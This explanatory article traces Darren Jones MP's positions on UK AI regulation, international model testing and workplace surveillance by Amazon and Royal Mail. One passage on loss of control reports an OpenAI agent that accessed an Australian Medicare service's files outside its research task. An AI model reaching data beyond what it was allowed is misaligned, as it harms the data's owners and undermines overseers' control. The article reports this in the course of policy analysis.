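# Darren Jones MP on AI regulation and technology's effect on work

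## Darren Jones's offices and Britain's rules on AI

Darren Jones is a British Labour politician and former technology lawyer who has been the MP for Bristol North West since June 2017. He has spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) for most of his time in Parliament, as a backbencher, as chair of a select committee (a cross-party group of MPs that examines a department's work, questions witnesses and publishes reports), as a minister, and since July 2026 as a backbencher again. Some of these roles gave him much more freedom to say what he thought than others, so the date of each statement matters.

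### From telecoms law to the Cabinet

Jones qualified as a solicitor and became an in-house lawyer at the telecoms company BT, advising it on data privacy, cyber-security, telecommunications and consumer law. The Industry Forum's *Darren Jones MP*, a short biography from his years as a committee chair, lists much the same specialisms. He therefore came to AI through data and consumer law. He continued some legal work under a consultancy contract with the law firm Kemp Little from October 2017 to October 2020, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Changes to the Register of Members' Interests*, a record of his declared interests. The last two payments covered under ten hours' work.

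In Parliament, Jones sat on the Science and Technology Committee from 2017 to 2020, although the Politics.co.uk profile *Darren Jones* gives two spells, 2017–19 and 2020–21. In 2021 he joined the committee that examined the draft Online Safety Bill. The same year Parliament passed his Forensic Science Regulator Act, which he had won the chance to propose in an earlier ballot for private members' bills. It gave the regulator legal powers over the companies that do forensic work for the police. The Act raised a question that also arises with AI, which is whether a regulator can rely on guidance or needs powers set out in law.

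His main offices since entering Parliament are these.

| Dates | Office | Whose position he gave |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 to May 2020 | Backbench MP, with a few weeks as an aide to two shadow ministers in 2020 | Mostly his own |
| May 2020 to September 2023 | Chair of the business committee | His own in speeches, the committee's in reports |
| September 2023 to July 2024 | Shadow Chief Secretary to the Treasury | The Labour front bench's |
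| July 2024 to September 2025 | Chief Secretary to the Treasury | The government's |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister and Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | The government's |
| Since 20 July 2026 | Backbench MP | His own |

The business committee was called Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy until 2023 and Business and Trade after that. Chairing it also gave Jones a seat on the Liaison Committee, where committee chairs question the prime minister. The Treasury job made him the chancellor's deputy, responsible for public spending, and he led the department's work on digital public services. In September 2025 Keir Starmer moved him to a new post in Downing Street and also made him Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, an old title that now goes to a senior Cabinet Office minister. Andy Burnham dropped him on becoming prime minister. The Prime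 Minister's Office notice *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) lists Jones among those who had "left the Government", and his Downing Street post ended when he left.

### Technology groups and declared interests

Jones has called himself a "techno-optimist". Alongside his official jobs he built up a collection of technology groups, the first of which was Labour Digital. The register lists it as a members' association for people interested in technology, while the Industry Forum calls it a centre-left think tank. Jones ran it until October 2023, a month after he joined the shadow cabinet. Between March 2018 and October 2019 he registered £52,000 of support for it. The Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, which funds political work, pledged £19,000 twice; Zebra Technologies, which makes barcode scanners and handheld computers, gave £10,000; and Jason Stockwood, a businessman, gave £4,000.

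The Interparliamentary Forum on Emerging Technologies (IFET) is an international network of legislators interested in how to regulate new technology. Its own pages variously call Jones its founder and its co-founder. He chaired its advisory board, unpaid, from May 2019 to July 2024. Until December 2022 it was called the Institute of Artificial Intelligence, the trading name of the Office for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Limited, a private company that was not part of the state. IFET's *Institute of AI Changes Name to Interparliamentary Forum on Emerging Technologies* attributes the change to its members' broadening interests. Jones gave up the chair when he joined the Treasury, according to IFET's *Samantha Niblett MP Appointed as New Chair of the Interparliamentary Forum*.

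He also chaired several all-party groups, which are informal clubs of MPs and peers and have no official standing. Speakers for Schools' *Darren Jones* lists three: one on technology and national security, one on data poverty, and the Parliamentary Information, Communication and Technology Forum. He now holds office in none of them, according to UK Parliament's *Darren Jones*.

MPs must declare any relevant interest when they speak. Jones did so at the start of both of his 2023 speeches on AI, on 22 May and 29 June, each time using the standard formula, which refers listeners to the register of interests without naming a specific interest. Parallel Parliament's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023) reproduces the May declaration from Hansard, the official record. Hansard's *Parliamentary Debates* (2023) includes the June declaration in that day's proceedings, and Parallel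 Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprints it.

Anyone who followed the pointer would have found little money from technology companies. The relevant entries were his unpaid roles as chair of Labour Digital and IFET. He also registered hospitality worth £950 for a conference run by Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm, and £1,231 for a trip to the Glastonbury festival from PRS for Music. He registered the Glastonbury trip on the day of the June debate. PRS collects royalties for songwriters, so it has a stake in what AI developers are allowed to do with music, but not in whether Britain gets an AI regulator.

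Jones's more direct links to the industry were older. In August 2018 the accountancy firm PwC paid £1,992.65 for a dinner to discuss AI, and that November Google paid £552.09 for him to attend an AI conference in Amsterdam. Entries stay on the register for twelve months after an interest ends, so both had gone long before 2023. His entry on the UK Parliament website in his last months as a minister included no AI companies. It listed £44,400 from Lord Sainsbury of Turville towards his staff and other costs, the cheap hire of a room for a constituency event, and a charitable fund that he directs.

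These sums give no good reason to think that a company bought his opinions. His own project is the likelier source of bias. The May debate was partly about the AI ethics recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. IFET promoted that recommendation, and its *Parliamentary Debate on AI Regulation & UNESCO's AI Ethics* reports that IFET's own chair secured the debate. IFET also announced that Jones had signed a cooperation agreement between IFET and UNESCO at a summit in Geneva. So he was promoting in the Commons a text that his network promoted outside it. That suggests conviction, which he had had four years to form, but he was already committed to a position before the debate.

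### How much each kind of statement shows

A backbench speech is the best evidence of what Jones himself believes, because he chooses the subject and the words without needing government clearance. This is especially true of the two 2023 debates, where he had no party line on a bill to defend. The first was an adjournment debate, a short slot in which one MP raises a matter and a minister replies. The second came through the Backbench Business Committee, which gives time to subjects that ordinary MPs ask for. Both speeches still call for some caution, because he was an opposition MP and criticising the Conservative government's policy was part of his job. In June he also introduced himself as chair of the business committee, which gave the House a reason to listen to him but did not make his speech the committee's view.

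A chair's question is much weaker evidence of his views, because its purpose is to get an answer on the record. A chair who asks a company whether software decides whom it dismisses may suspect that it does, or may be giving the company a chance to deny a trade union's complaint. The question shows that he thought the matter worth the committee's time, but only further evidence, such as a later speech, can show what he made of the answer.

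Committee reports carry more authority than Jones's own statements but reveal less about his views, because they are the work of a group. The chair normally brings a draft, which the members amend and then agree. Seats on Commons committees follow the balance of parties in the House, so Conservatives could outvote the other members throughout his time as chair. A recommendation is therefore one that Jones was willing to publish and enough Conservatives would accept. He may have wanted to go further, but the minutes seldom show whether he did, because a committee chair votes only to break a tie.

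Jones was a minister from July 2024 to July 2026. Under collective responsibility, ministers must publicly support agreed government policy or resign, even if they argued against it in private. His statements from those two years are therefore much better evidence of the government's position than of his own. His silences are even weaker evidence of his views, since a minister who never mentions an AI law may still want one. Shadow ministers are bound by a looser version of the same rule, so this caution partly applies from September 2023.

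Jones very probably believes any point he made as a backbencher, repeated in office and kept making after Burnham dropped him. A point he made only as a minister may well have been the government's line at the time.

His present freedom also has limits. He told LabourList (2026) in September that he was "very happy being a backbencher for a bit", but also that he would like to return to the Cabinet one day, which would be the prime minister's decision. On 30 November 2026 he gave a lecture, published in shortened form as Jones (2026), *A modern Britain*, in which he named recursive self-improvement among the dangers of AI. This is a process in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human involvement. On the same day Burnham read MPs a letter about the same danger from the AI Security Institute, a government body, as the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate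 with Andy Burnham*, shows, so Jones was taking no risk with his party leader by giving this warning.

### The 2023 white paper

Much of what Jones said about regulation in 2023 was a response to the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published on 29 March 2023. A white paper states government policy, often for comment before any law. Ministers had promised this one in July 2022 for "later in the year", according to Hansard's *AI* (2022).

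The government began by declining to define AI in law, saying the technology would outpace any definition, and instead identified two traits. AI systems are adaptive, meaning they learn patterns from data and may draw inferences their programmers did not foresee, which makes it hard to explain what they do. Some are also autonomous, acting without a person's express intent or continuing control, which makes it hard to say who is responsible.

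From there ministers chose to regulate uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. Their example was a chatbot. One that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. Whoever regulated the use would apply five principles:

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Systems should work reliably and securely throughout their life, and the people who run them should keep assessing the risks.
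- **Appropriate transparency and explainability.** People should be able to learn when, how and why an organisation uses AI, and to get some account of how it reaches decisions, in proportion to the risk.
- **Fairness.** AI should not undermine anyone's legal rights, discriminate unfairly or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance.** There should be effective oversight of a system, and clear lines of responsibility for it from development to use.
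- **Contestability and redress.** Where appropriate, people should be able to challenge an AI decision that harms them.

Ministers left these to existing regulators, such as the data protection and medicines watchdogs, and ruled out a new AI regulator, which they thought would bring "complexity and confusion". A small team inside government would watch for gaps, keep a register of risks and help the regulators agree. The government imagined, for example, the equality commission, the data protection regulator and the inspectorate for employment agencies writing joint guidance for a firm whose software shortlists job applicants.

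The principles had no legal force. Regulators were to apply them with the powers they already had, and the government said that the scheme would create no new rights or routes to redress "at this stage". The fifth principle therefore gave a rejected job applicant nothing beyond what the law already offered.

In her foreword, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, gave the main reason for not legislating: "By rushing to legislate too early, we would risk placing undue burdens on businesses." Ministers worried most about small companies, since the great majority of British digital firms employ fewer than 50 people. They also argued that fixed rules would slow the state's response to changes in AI, and that they needed better evidence before deciding what to put into law. After a trial period, "when parliamentary time allows", they expected to give regulators a legal duty to have "due regard"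 to the principles. A regulator would have to show that it had considered each principle, but could conclude that its sector needed no action. If the voluntary scheme seemed to be working, ministers would not introduce the duty.

The government's own text contains part of the case against the plan. Ministers conceded that some regulators had little capacity or AI expertise, that some doubted they had the legal basis to apply the principles, and that some risks fell between regulators or outside all of their remits. Businesses had complained that the existing patchwork of rules was hard to follow. For example, an insurer that wanted to use AI to set prices might have to work through data protection, equality, consumer and financial services law.

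Another difficulty is that regulating by use works well enough for the shop's chatbot but much less well for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some of the danger may lie in what a model can do before anyone has put it to a particular use, when no sector's regulator is clearly in charge.

Donelan acknowledged that some people feared AI would replace them at work, but said she hoped it would take over form-filling and give teachers more time to teach and police officers more time on the beat.

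Jones held his first debate on AI regulation less than eight weeks after the white paper came out. Three years later, Labour was in power and MPs were still waiting for a law. In a May 2026 exchange that Westminster Brief reprints from Hansard, one MP asked "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" and the minister replied with progress figures for a different plan, on the opportunities from AI. Jones was in the Cabinet at the time, so he could not have asked the question in public.

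## His case for AI legislation and international testing

Jones made his fullest case for AI legislation in the adjournment debate of 22 May 2023 (Hansard, 2023). He argued that after Brexit, Britain could either carry on as it was and decline or use new technology to modernise. To modernise, he said, Parliament would first have to deal with the risks.

### Four types of AI and three levels of risk

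He borrowed a definition of AI from Google and then sorted AI systems into four types, as StreetGuide's *National AI Strategy and UNESCO AI Ethics Framework* (2023), a transcript of the debate, shows:

1. Reactive machines follow rules that people wrote in advance, and do not learn. His example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997.
2. Limited memory machines learn from data through a neural network, a system loosely modelled on the brain. He said these were the ones in use today.
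3. Theory of mind machines would recognise emotions and respond to people as another person would. Some people, he noted, thought ChatGPT showed that such machines were close.
4. Self-aware machines would know that they exist and would match or exceed human abilities. "Thankfully", as far as he knew, there were none.

He then grouped uses of AI by risk. Finding things on the internet or booking a restaurant was low risk. AI that could do the work of a junior solicitor or a journalist, or a student's homework, was medium risk, which he also called disruptive. He gave the same rating to technology that employers impose on workers without consulting them. His high risks were to national security and human rights. They included live facial recognition that wrongly identifies someone as a criminal, a language model that helps a terrorist build a bomb, new kinds of cyber-attack, and deepfakes (realistic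 fake video, photos or audio) made to interfere with an election or to fake a hostage recording of someone's children.

The four types do little to support the three levels, because the types sort systems by ability and the levels sort uses by the harm they might do. Nearly all his examples, from web search to bomb-making, involve limited memory machines, so a regulator who knew only a system's type would know almost nothing about its risk. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or lead police to pursue the wrong person. A simple program that doesn't learn could still do serious harm by wrongly stopping people's benefits.

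Capability matters at the top of Jones's risk scale, because a model can help someone build a bomb only if it is capable enough. But his four types of AI are too coarse to capture this, since the chatbots of 2023 and the far stronger models of 2026 would probably both count as limited memory machines. A law based on his speech would have to start from the risk levels and add a measure of capability for frontier AI, which he did not provide.

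He compared his levels to the European Union's risk-based rules and contrasted both with the British plan, although the white paper also regulated AI by its uses. He and the government therefore differed less on what to regulate than on whether a new law was needed.

### What he asked ministers to do

Jones agreed with ministers that "an innovation-led approach is the right approach". He wanted any rules to be flexible and not to drive technology companies out of Britain. But he objected that ministers had taken "innovation-led" to mean no new legislation, and had left existing regulators, "some with the capacity and expertise required, but most without", to publish guidance. He called the result "not fit for purpose". He gave no figures for the regulators' shortcomings, but ministers had already conceded in the white paper that some regulators lacked staff and expertise.

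He also complained that the government was loosening other rules that affect AI, citing its data protection bill, which relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions about people and left individuals to complain afterwards. In his speech on the bill, included in *4 Darren Jones debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology* (2023), he added up the time limits at each stage of a complaint and found that it could take 20 months.

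He instead wanted "innovation" in the way Parliament makes law. He pointed to the Online Safety Bill as a warning of how far technology can move while MPs are still legislating. He did not describe what a more flexible law would look like. The usual method is to pass a short act and let ministers or regulators fill in and update the details. But in the data bill speech he had attacked "Henry VIII powers", which let ministers change acts of Parliament without the full parliamentary process. An AI law that could be updated quickly would probably need something similar, and he did not say how he would reconcile this with his objection to those powers.

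Jones was more specific about international testing. He said he had written to the government at the end of April 2023, asking ministers to do more to bring countries together to test the most advanced AI safely. He wanted Britain to work mainly with the United States and Canada, and with China if possible, because the leading companies outside Britain were working there. He doubted that existing forums, such as the OECD and the AI talks the G7 had just launched at Hiroshima, could build the shared testing facilities some people had called for or keep track of what companies were doing. Nothing in his description of the letter suggests that he wanted a law compelling companies to take part.

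Jones relied less on the UNESCO framework, which the organisation's 193 member states adopted in 2021. It gives governments one method for assessing how ready they are for AI and another for assessing the ethical impact of particular systems. Jones called it a basis for adopting AI safely and asked what Britain had done to implement it. He thought it was insufficient by itself, so he went on to ask for testing and new legislation.

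He pressed for action on election deepfakes without proposing a particular measure. He had already raised them on 3 May with Chloe Smith, then technology secretary. She replied that electoral law covered offences such as false statements by candidates, and that regulators would apply guidance with help from a central team. That was a weak answer, because a fake video from an anonymous account is not a statement by a candidate. He had also submitted a written question. Scully (2023) replied in *Misinformation* on the day of the debate, describing government efforts to promote trusted news sources and counter disinformation.

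Jones told MPs that OpenAI had that day proposed an international body to oversee high-risk AI, and asked whether it would not be great to base it in Britain. IFET's summary of the debate credits him with calling for Britain to host a global summit on AI safety, but the transcript contains no such call.

### The minister's reply

Paul Scully, a junior technology minister, urged Jones to "exercise caution" in saying that the government saw no need for legislation. He said ministers were building on existing law "at the moment".

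Scully had a reasonable argument, but it was hard to find in a speech that mostly listed programmes and sums of money. A bank that uses AI to refuse loans must already obey several sets of laws. Ministers could use sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new products or rules, to find out where those laws fell short before asking Parliament to fill the gaps. The technology was also changing quickly. As Scully said, most people had first heard of ChatGPT only a few months earlier, and an act drafted around the chatbots of 2023 could have soon become outdated.

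Meanwhile the government was putting £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government. Britain gained that expertise without an act of Parliament, and an act alone would not have supplied it. Ministers also continued to present their plan as provisional, calling the white paper their "first steps" towards a framework in a statement published by UK Parliament that September.

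Scully left several of Jones's points unanswered. He did not address the regulators' lack of capacity, and in the debate he did not mention election deepfakes. When Jones asked about the G7's Hiroshima AI talks, Scully described a separate agreement between Britain and Japan, also made at Hiroshima. He said the government's work "aligns with the values" of UNESCO's framework, and cited a data project on net zero and a course that retrains graduates in AI. Neither is evidence that the framework had changed anything Britain did.

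### The UKTN interview and the 2023 summit

In July, Jones told the technology news site UKTN that most regulators lacked the capacity to regulate AI and that there was "no formal coordination between them" (*Government's plan to regulate AI is insufficient, says Labour's Darren Jones*). The white paper had promised a central team to help with that, so his criticism applied better to the existing arrangements than to the plan. He thought Britain might not need an entirely new AI regulator, but he wanted a "new regulatory design" in which adequately funded regulators coordinated better.

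He was also less positive about the EU's approach than he had been in May. He found its attempt to anticipate and prevent harm "admirable", but doubted that lawmakers anywhere could foresee the dangers of AI well enough to do it. He objected that the EU had ended up banning certain things, such as facial recognition. In May he had told MPs to put safeguards in place before any high-risk outcome, "not in the aftermath of a tragedy or scandal", and facial recognition had been his first example of a high risk. The two views are compatible if he wanted a law that gave regulators general powers and let them decide later which uses to restrict, but he did not say so in the interview. In his speech of 29 June, which was mainly about work, he said the government's role in that debate was "not about legislation and regulation".

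Jones assessed the prospects for Sunak's November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park about ten weeks before it met, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023). He divided the safety problem into national security and economic risks, and divided national security risks into military and civil ones. He saw little hope of agreement on military uses, and noted that Britain itself had at times blocked UN talks on autonomous weapons. He wrote that China should attend, although its presence would take military questions off the agenda. By the time the summit met, he was shadow Chief Secretary to the Treasury and AI was no longer his subject.

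The summit produced an agreement that included China. Bhatti (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, told MPs that 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration that AI should be safe and trustworthy. Leading companies also accepted that governments should have a role in testing their models. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the results were at the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks before. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the Commons technology committee, also called the summit a success. But he said in PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* that the government would have to act if it found something dangerous in a model, and that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined."

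In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop shared methods for testing models and to run at least one joint test, according to UK Parliament (2024). The agreement was close to what Jones had asked for in his letter, at least with one of his three countries, and it needed no legislation. China signed the Bletchley declaration, but that fell well short of testing models together.

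### The law Labour promised

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The technology department repeated the promise in a written answer in January 2025 and added that the government would put the institute on "a permanent footing" (UK Parliament, 2025). On 30 June 2025 an MP asked whether ministers would make companies test their models before deploying them. Feryal Clark, a technology minister, replied on 8 July that the government "will bring forward AI legislation" (Parallel Parliament).

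By the beginning of December 2026, Labour had not passed an act setting the promised rules for frontier developers. It had legislated against some harmful uses, including AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. A separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, was before the House of Lords in October 2026.

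Jones was a minister for most of this period. The technology department made the promises of an AI law, and collective responsibility kept him from complaining about the delay in public, so it is impossible to tell from his time in office whether he had changed his mind since 2023.

### The lecture and the government's position in autumn 2026

In his lecture of 30 November 2026, Jones was free to return to the subject, but he dealt with safety in two sentences before moving on to the economy. He spoke of a "huge risk, from rogue AI and cyber-attacks to recursive self-improvement", and described the last as the point at which people might start to lose control of the systems they have built. He expected safety and human oversight to become "a major feature of our debates next year". He did not propose a law, a regulator or a testing scheme there.

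Cyber-attacks were on his list in 2023, but loss of control was new. The closest he had come to it before was saying that self-aware machines did not yet exist. AI systems would not need to be self-aware to build better AI systems, so loss of control falls outside his old classification.

The evidence for the three dangers varies in strength. AI agents had already acted outside their instructions. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching health statistics got into files belonging to an Australian government Medicare service, as Carrillo (2026) reported in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript. Recursive self-improvement is more speculative. AISI wrote to Burnham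 with evidence that AI was speeding up the development of new models, but called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had spent the autumn moving towards stronger measures without committing to a frontier AI law. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who now chairs the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A week later he was looking for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026). On 12 October, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say that legislation was necessary yet.

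Most of what Narayan (2026) announced that day in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* concerned the state's own defences. He told MPs that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 weaknesses in government software, and that officials were planning how to respond if AI agents caused serious harm. He was also considering whether to strengthen the cyber security bill to cover loss of control.

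Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. In September it had asked, in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), whether safety testing before release should be a legal requirement. In its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the committee concluded that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and identified ten gaps. It praised AISI's work but pointed out that AISI is not a regulator. AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or hear about an incident. Voluntary cooperation also does not settle what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

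Twelve days later Burnham offered four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. Byrne said they echoed much of his committee's report. The principles and the report cover similar subjects, but the committee wanted legal powers, while Burnham presented his principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" before Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

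| Issue | Gap identified by Byrne's committee | Narayan in October | Burnham's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing models before release | No legal power to require access | Keep access by working with the companies and the US government | No separate principle |
| Reporting incidents | No legal duty on companies | Consider how to identify and report near misses | Developers should report incidents rapidly |
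| Checking safety claims | No independent verification | Explore how British hardware expertise could help | Independent experts, perhaps inside the companies |
| Stopping a dangerous model | No power to restrict or halt its use | Told developers not to release what they cannot control | People must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong |

On 4 December, the chair of the Commons technology committee added to the pressure for a law by calling for urgent regulation after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption that protects internet traffic (PoliticsHome, *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair*, 2026).

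### Whether existing regulators need new powers

The main disagreement since 2023 has been whether existing regulators can manage AI's risks with their current powers. For many everyday uses they probably can. If a lender's software discriminates or a hospital's diagnostic tool fails, a regulator already has laws to enforce. It may lack staff who understand the software, or an agreement with other regulators about who should act. Those were Jones's main complaints in 2023, and money and better organisation would do much to address them. New law would still help where a use falls between two regulators' remits.

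Hiring more people would not give any regulator the right to inspect an unreleased frontier AI model or stop its release. The best argument against new powers is that cooperation has worked so far. AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and companies might share less with an institute that could punish them. British law would also have limited reach, as Byrne's committee accepted, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

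Those are good reasons not to expect too much from a British act, but they do not make voluntary access secure. Narayan told MPs that he had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to "retain" AISI's access, which implies that Britain could have lost it. In his October speech he compared the present to 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors because earlier factory laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has more than a hundred specialists but no law to enforce. Clark asked in 2023 what the government would do if it found a dangerous model, and the law still provides no answer.

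The case for new powers is therefore much stronger for frontier AI than for everyday uses. In 2023, Jones gave more weight to everyday uses, calling for legislation mainly because ordinary regulators lacked capacity. For the most advanced models, he asked ministers to organise international testing, which they partly did. Since leaving office, he has not said publicly whether he now thinks this testing should be compulsory.

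## Technology in the workplace: his committee work and 2023 speeches

As chair of the business committee (then BEIS), Jones questioned employers in the winter before his first AI debate about algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor or judge people's work. He gave his own view in the Commons on 29 June 2023.

### The labour market report

The BEIS Committee opened its inquiry into the labour market in May 2022, when employers were short of staff, and published its report, *Post-pandemic economic growth*, on 21 April 2023. About 500,000 people had left the workforce since the start of the pandemic, and there were only 1.1 unemployed people for every vacancy. In those conditions, automation looked more like a help than a threat. In City AM's *Shrinking workforce limiting UK economic growth, MPs warn*, Jones commented on the "shrinking and ageing" labour market.

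On job losses, the committee cited research that the accountancy firm PwC did for the government in 2021. PwC estimated that about 7% of existing jobs had a high (over 70%) chance of being automated within five years, 18% within ten and just under 30% within twenty. It also expected AI to create many jobs by raising productivity and growth. PwC's research and the committee's session on AI at work, held on 15 November 2022, both came before ChatGPT, which was released about two weeks after the session. Members acknowledged that they had taken no detailed evidence on large language models, so their report is more useful on warehouse software than on these models.

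They also heard conflicting evidence on productivity. Neil Ross of TechUK, a trade association, cited an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could raise British labour productivity by 25% by 2035. In the second panel that day, Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called the research on this "inconclusive" (BEIS Committee, *Post-pandemic economic growth*, 2022). The committee included Ross's figure in its report but not Kind's caution.

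Much of the evidence on monitoring came from unions. Prospect told members that one in five British workers was subject to surveillance software. GMB, which represents close to 500,000 workers, had survey responses from just over 1,500. Of these, 32% said surveillance at work was harming their mental health, rising to almost 50% among those who knew that their employer used algorithms to manage them. The second figure is weak because only 4% of members said they knew this for a fact, which would be about 60 people if it comes from the same survey. But the 4% still matters, because workers who do not know that software is being used to assess them cannot challenge the results.

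The BEIS Committee concluded that AI and automation were "here to stay" and that people should not see them solely as a threat to jobs. It thought surveillance could be useful within limits that employers had agreed with their staff, but would probably damage morale if they imposed it heavy-handedly. It asked the government to:

- require businesses to assess the effects of new workplace technology;
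- give workers a right to notice and consultation when technology would put them under surveillance or significantly change their work;
- consult on an enforceable code of practice for workplace surveillance;
- set up a taskforce, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), to report by autumn 2024 on whether labour law needed strengthening.

The committee also gave the regulators in the 2023 white paper three months to explain what expertise they had on AI at work. The official who oversees labour market enforcement had already told members that the three enforcement bodies were "already stretched" and knew little about AI. This evidence supports Jones's complaint about regulators better than anything he cited in his May speech calling for AI legislation.

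Six of the committee's eleven members were Conservatives. At the November hearing one of them, Mark Pawsey, asked GMB's Laurence Turner whether he wanted employers to return to "the bad old ways of the Industrial Revolution". The report's wording was compatible with both men's positions, since ministers could create the right to consultation by statute "or by other means". Jones gave a personal opinion only once in that panel, when he used the word "horrifying" for software Kind had described, which was designed to assess from an interviewee's facial movements whether they would be a trustworthy employee.

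The Business and Trade Committee published the government's response on 20 July 2023 in *Post-pandemic economic growth*. Ministers did not create the right to consultation, and the data bill that the committee had suggested using for it lapsed at the 2024 election. On 8 July 2026, the Labour government opened a consultation on much the same question. *UK Government Consults on Workplace Monitoring Technologies* (Margolis and Drury, 2026) lists a statutory code and a new legal duty to consult and negotiate among the options. Ministers could also leave the law unchanged, according to BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies*. Jones was still in the Cabinet then, but that does not show that he had pushed for the consultation.

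### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon sent Brian Palmer, a head of public policy for its European business, to the November session. When Jones asked about surveillance, Palmer replied that the company's systems were "not primarily or even secondarily to identify under-performers", according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Faces Renewed Pressure From UK Lawmakers Over Warehouse Conditions* (2023). Jones then brought up an older constituent whom the system had judged too slow. He told Palmer that declining to discuss individual cases would be "a cop out answer", according to GMB's *Amazon slammed for 'misleading' MPs over worker monitoring* (2022). Jones asked for a yes or no on whether Amazon tracked its warehouse workers' productivity, and Palmer said yes. Palmer also confirmed a "three strikes and out" policy but said very few people left over their performance, according to the health and safety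 magazine SHP (2022).

Palmer's two answers are compatible, because a scanner can be mainly for tracking parcels and still produce the numbers that lead to someone losing their job.

Foxglove, a legal non-profit that supports Amazon workers, complained to the committee on 2 December. Its *Busting Amazon's myths about its unsafe warehouses and management by algorithm* (2022) compares several of Palmer's claims with records from American labour cases and calls them "misleading at best". Jones put the complaint to Amazon on 10 January in the BEIS Committee's letter *AI and technology in the workplace* (2023). He acknowledged that most of the evidence was American and asked whether the same practices applied in Britain. Under the guidance Foxglove described, 30 to 59 minutes of idle time over a rolling year brought a first written warning, and more than 120 minutes in one day meant dismissal.

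He also asked what Amazon meant by saying it based performance on what employees were "naturally setting" themselves. This may have been his best question, because if a company sets its target at the average pace, around half its workers will start below it, and those who speed up to be safe will raise the target for everyone else. A target well below the average would be much less harsh.

Amazon later told the committee that Palmer had not been fully correct about dismissal after three productivity flags. Members were still dissatisfied, and Jones wrote again on 24 March. In April the BEIS Committee reported evidence that Amazon's surveillance was leading to "distrust, micromanagement and, in some cases, disciplinary action". The committee accepted that the algorithms did not make the decisions, but found that they helped identify workers whose performance was a problem. Amazon rejected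 criticism of its practices in a statement to LondonLovesBusiness (*MPs are dissatisfied over the failure of Amazon to be proactive*).

### Royal Mail's handheld computers

Jones had better evidence against Royal Mail, because postal workers sent it to him. He first questioned its chief executive, Simon Thompson, on 17 January 2023. Workers had told Jones that they were having to run from door to door because their PDAs, the handheld computers they use to scan items and follow their routes, were telling them to be quicker.

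In the transcript of the BEIS Committee's *Royal Mail and the Post Office* (2023), Thompson said he was not aware of any technology that told people to work more quickly. He said Royal Mail used the timings to give customers a delivery window and did not use them "in any form of penal way". Jones ended by telling Thompson that the answers to all the questions had been yes "in the long run", although Thompson had denied much of what Jones put to him.

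Nearly 1,500 messages then reached the committee from people across the country. Jones recalled Thompson on 22 February and had him testify under oath, which committees rarely require. The transcript, like that of the first hearing, is titled *Royal Mail and the Post Office* (BEIS Committee, 2023). Jones displayed maps of delivery rounds on which yellow dots marked where a worker had stood still, with bigger dots for longer stops. A bar chart from one delivery office compared how many minutes individual workers had been stationary on a single day. Someone at another office had written "don't get caught" on a whiteboard beside a list of workers and their delivery speeds.

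Thompson said displays like these broke company policy. The tracking system existed to balance the workload between routes, under a 2018 agreement with the Communication Workers Union. Jones asked what happened to people slower than average. Ricky McAulay, the operations development director, said managers would look for a reason, such as a closed road, and would not accuse anyone of being slow. Jones replied that if a route has a target time, anyone who misses it is too slow by definition.

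In his defence, Thompson said that managers had used the data in only 16 conduct cases out of 3.6 million delivery rounds over three months. That comparison may understate the problem, because the complaints were mostly about managers calling people in for a talk, which need not lead to a conduct case. The number of rounds does not show how often those talks happened. The committee's evidence could not show how common they were either, since people with a grievance were the most likely to write in. McAulay also pointed out that the pictures came from a handful of Royal Mail's 1,250 delivery units.

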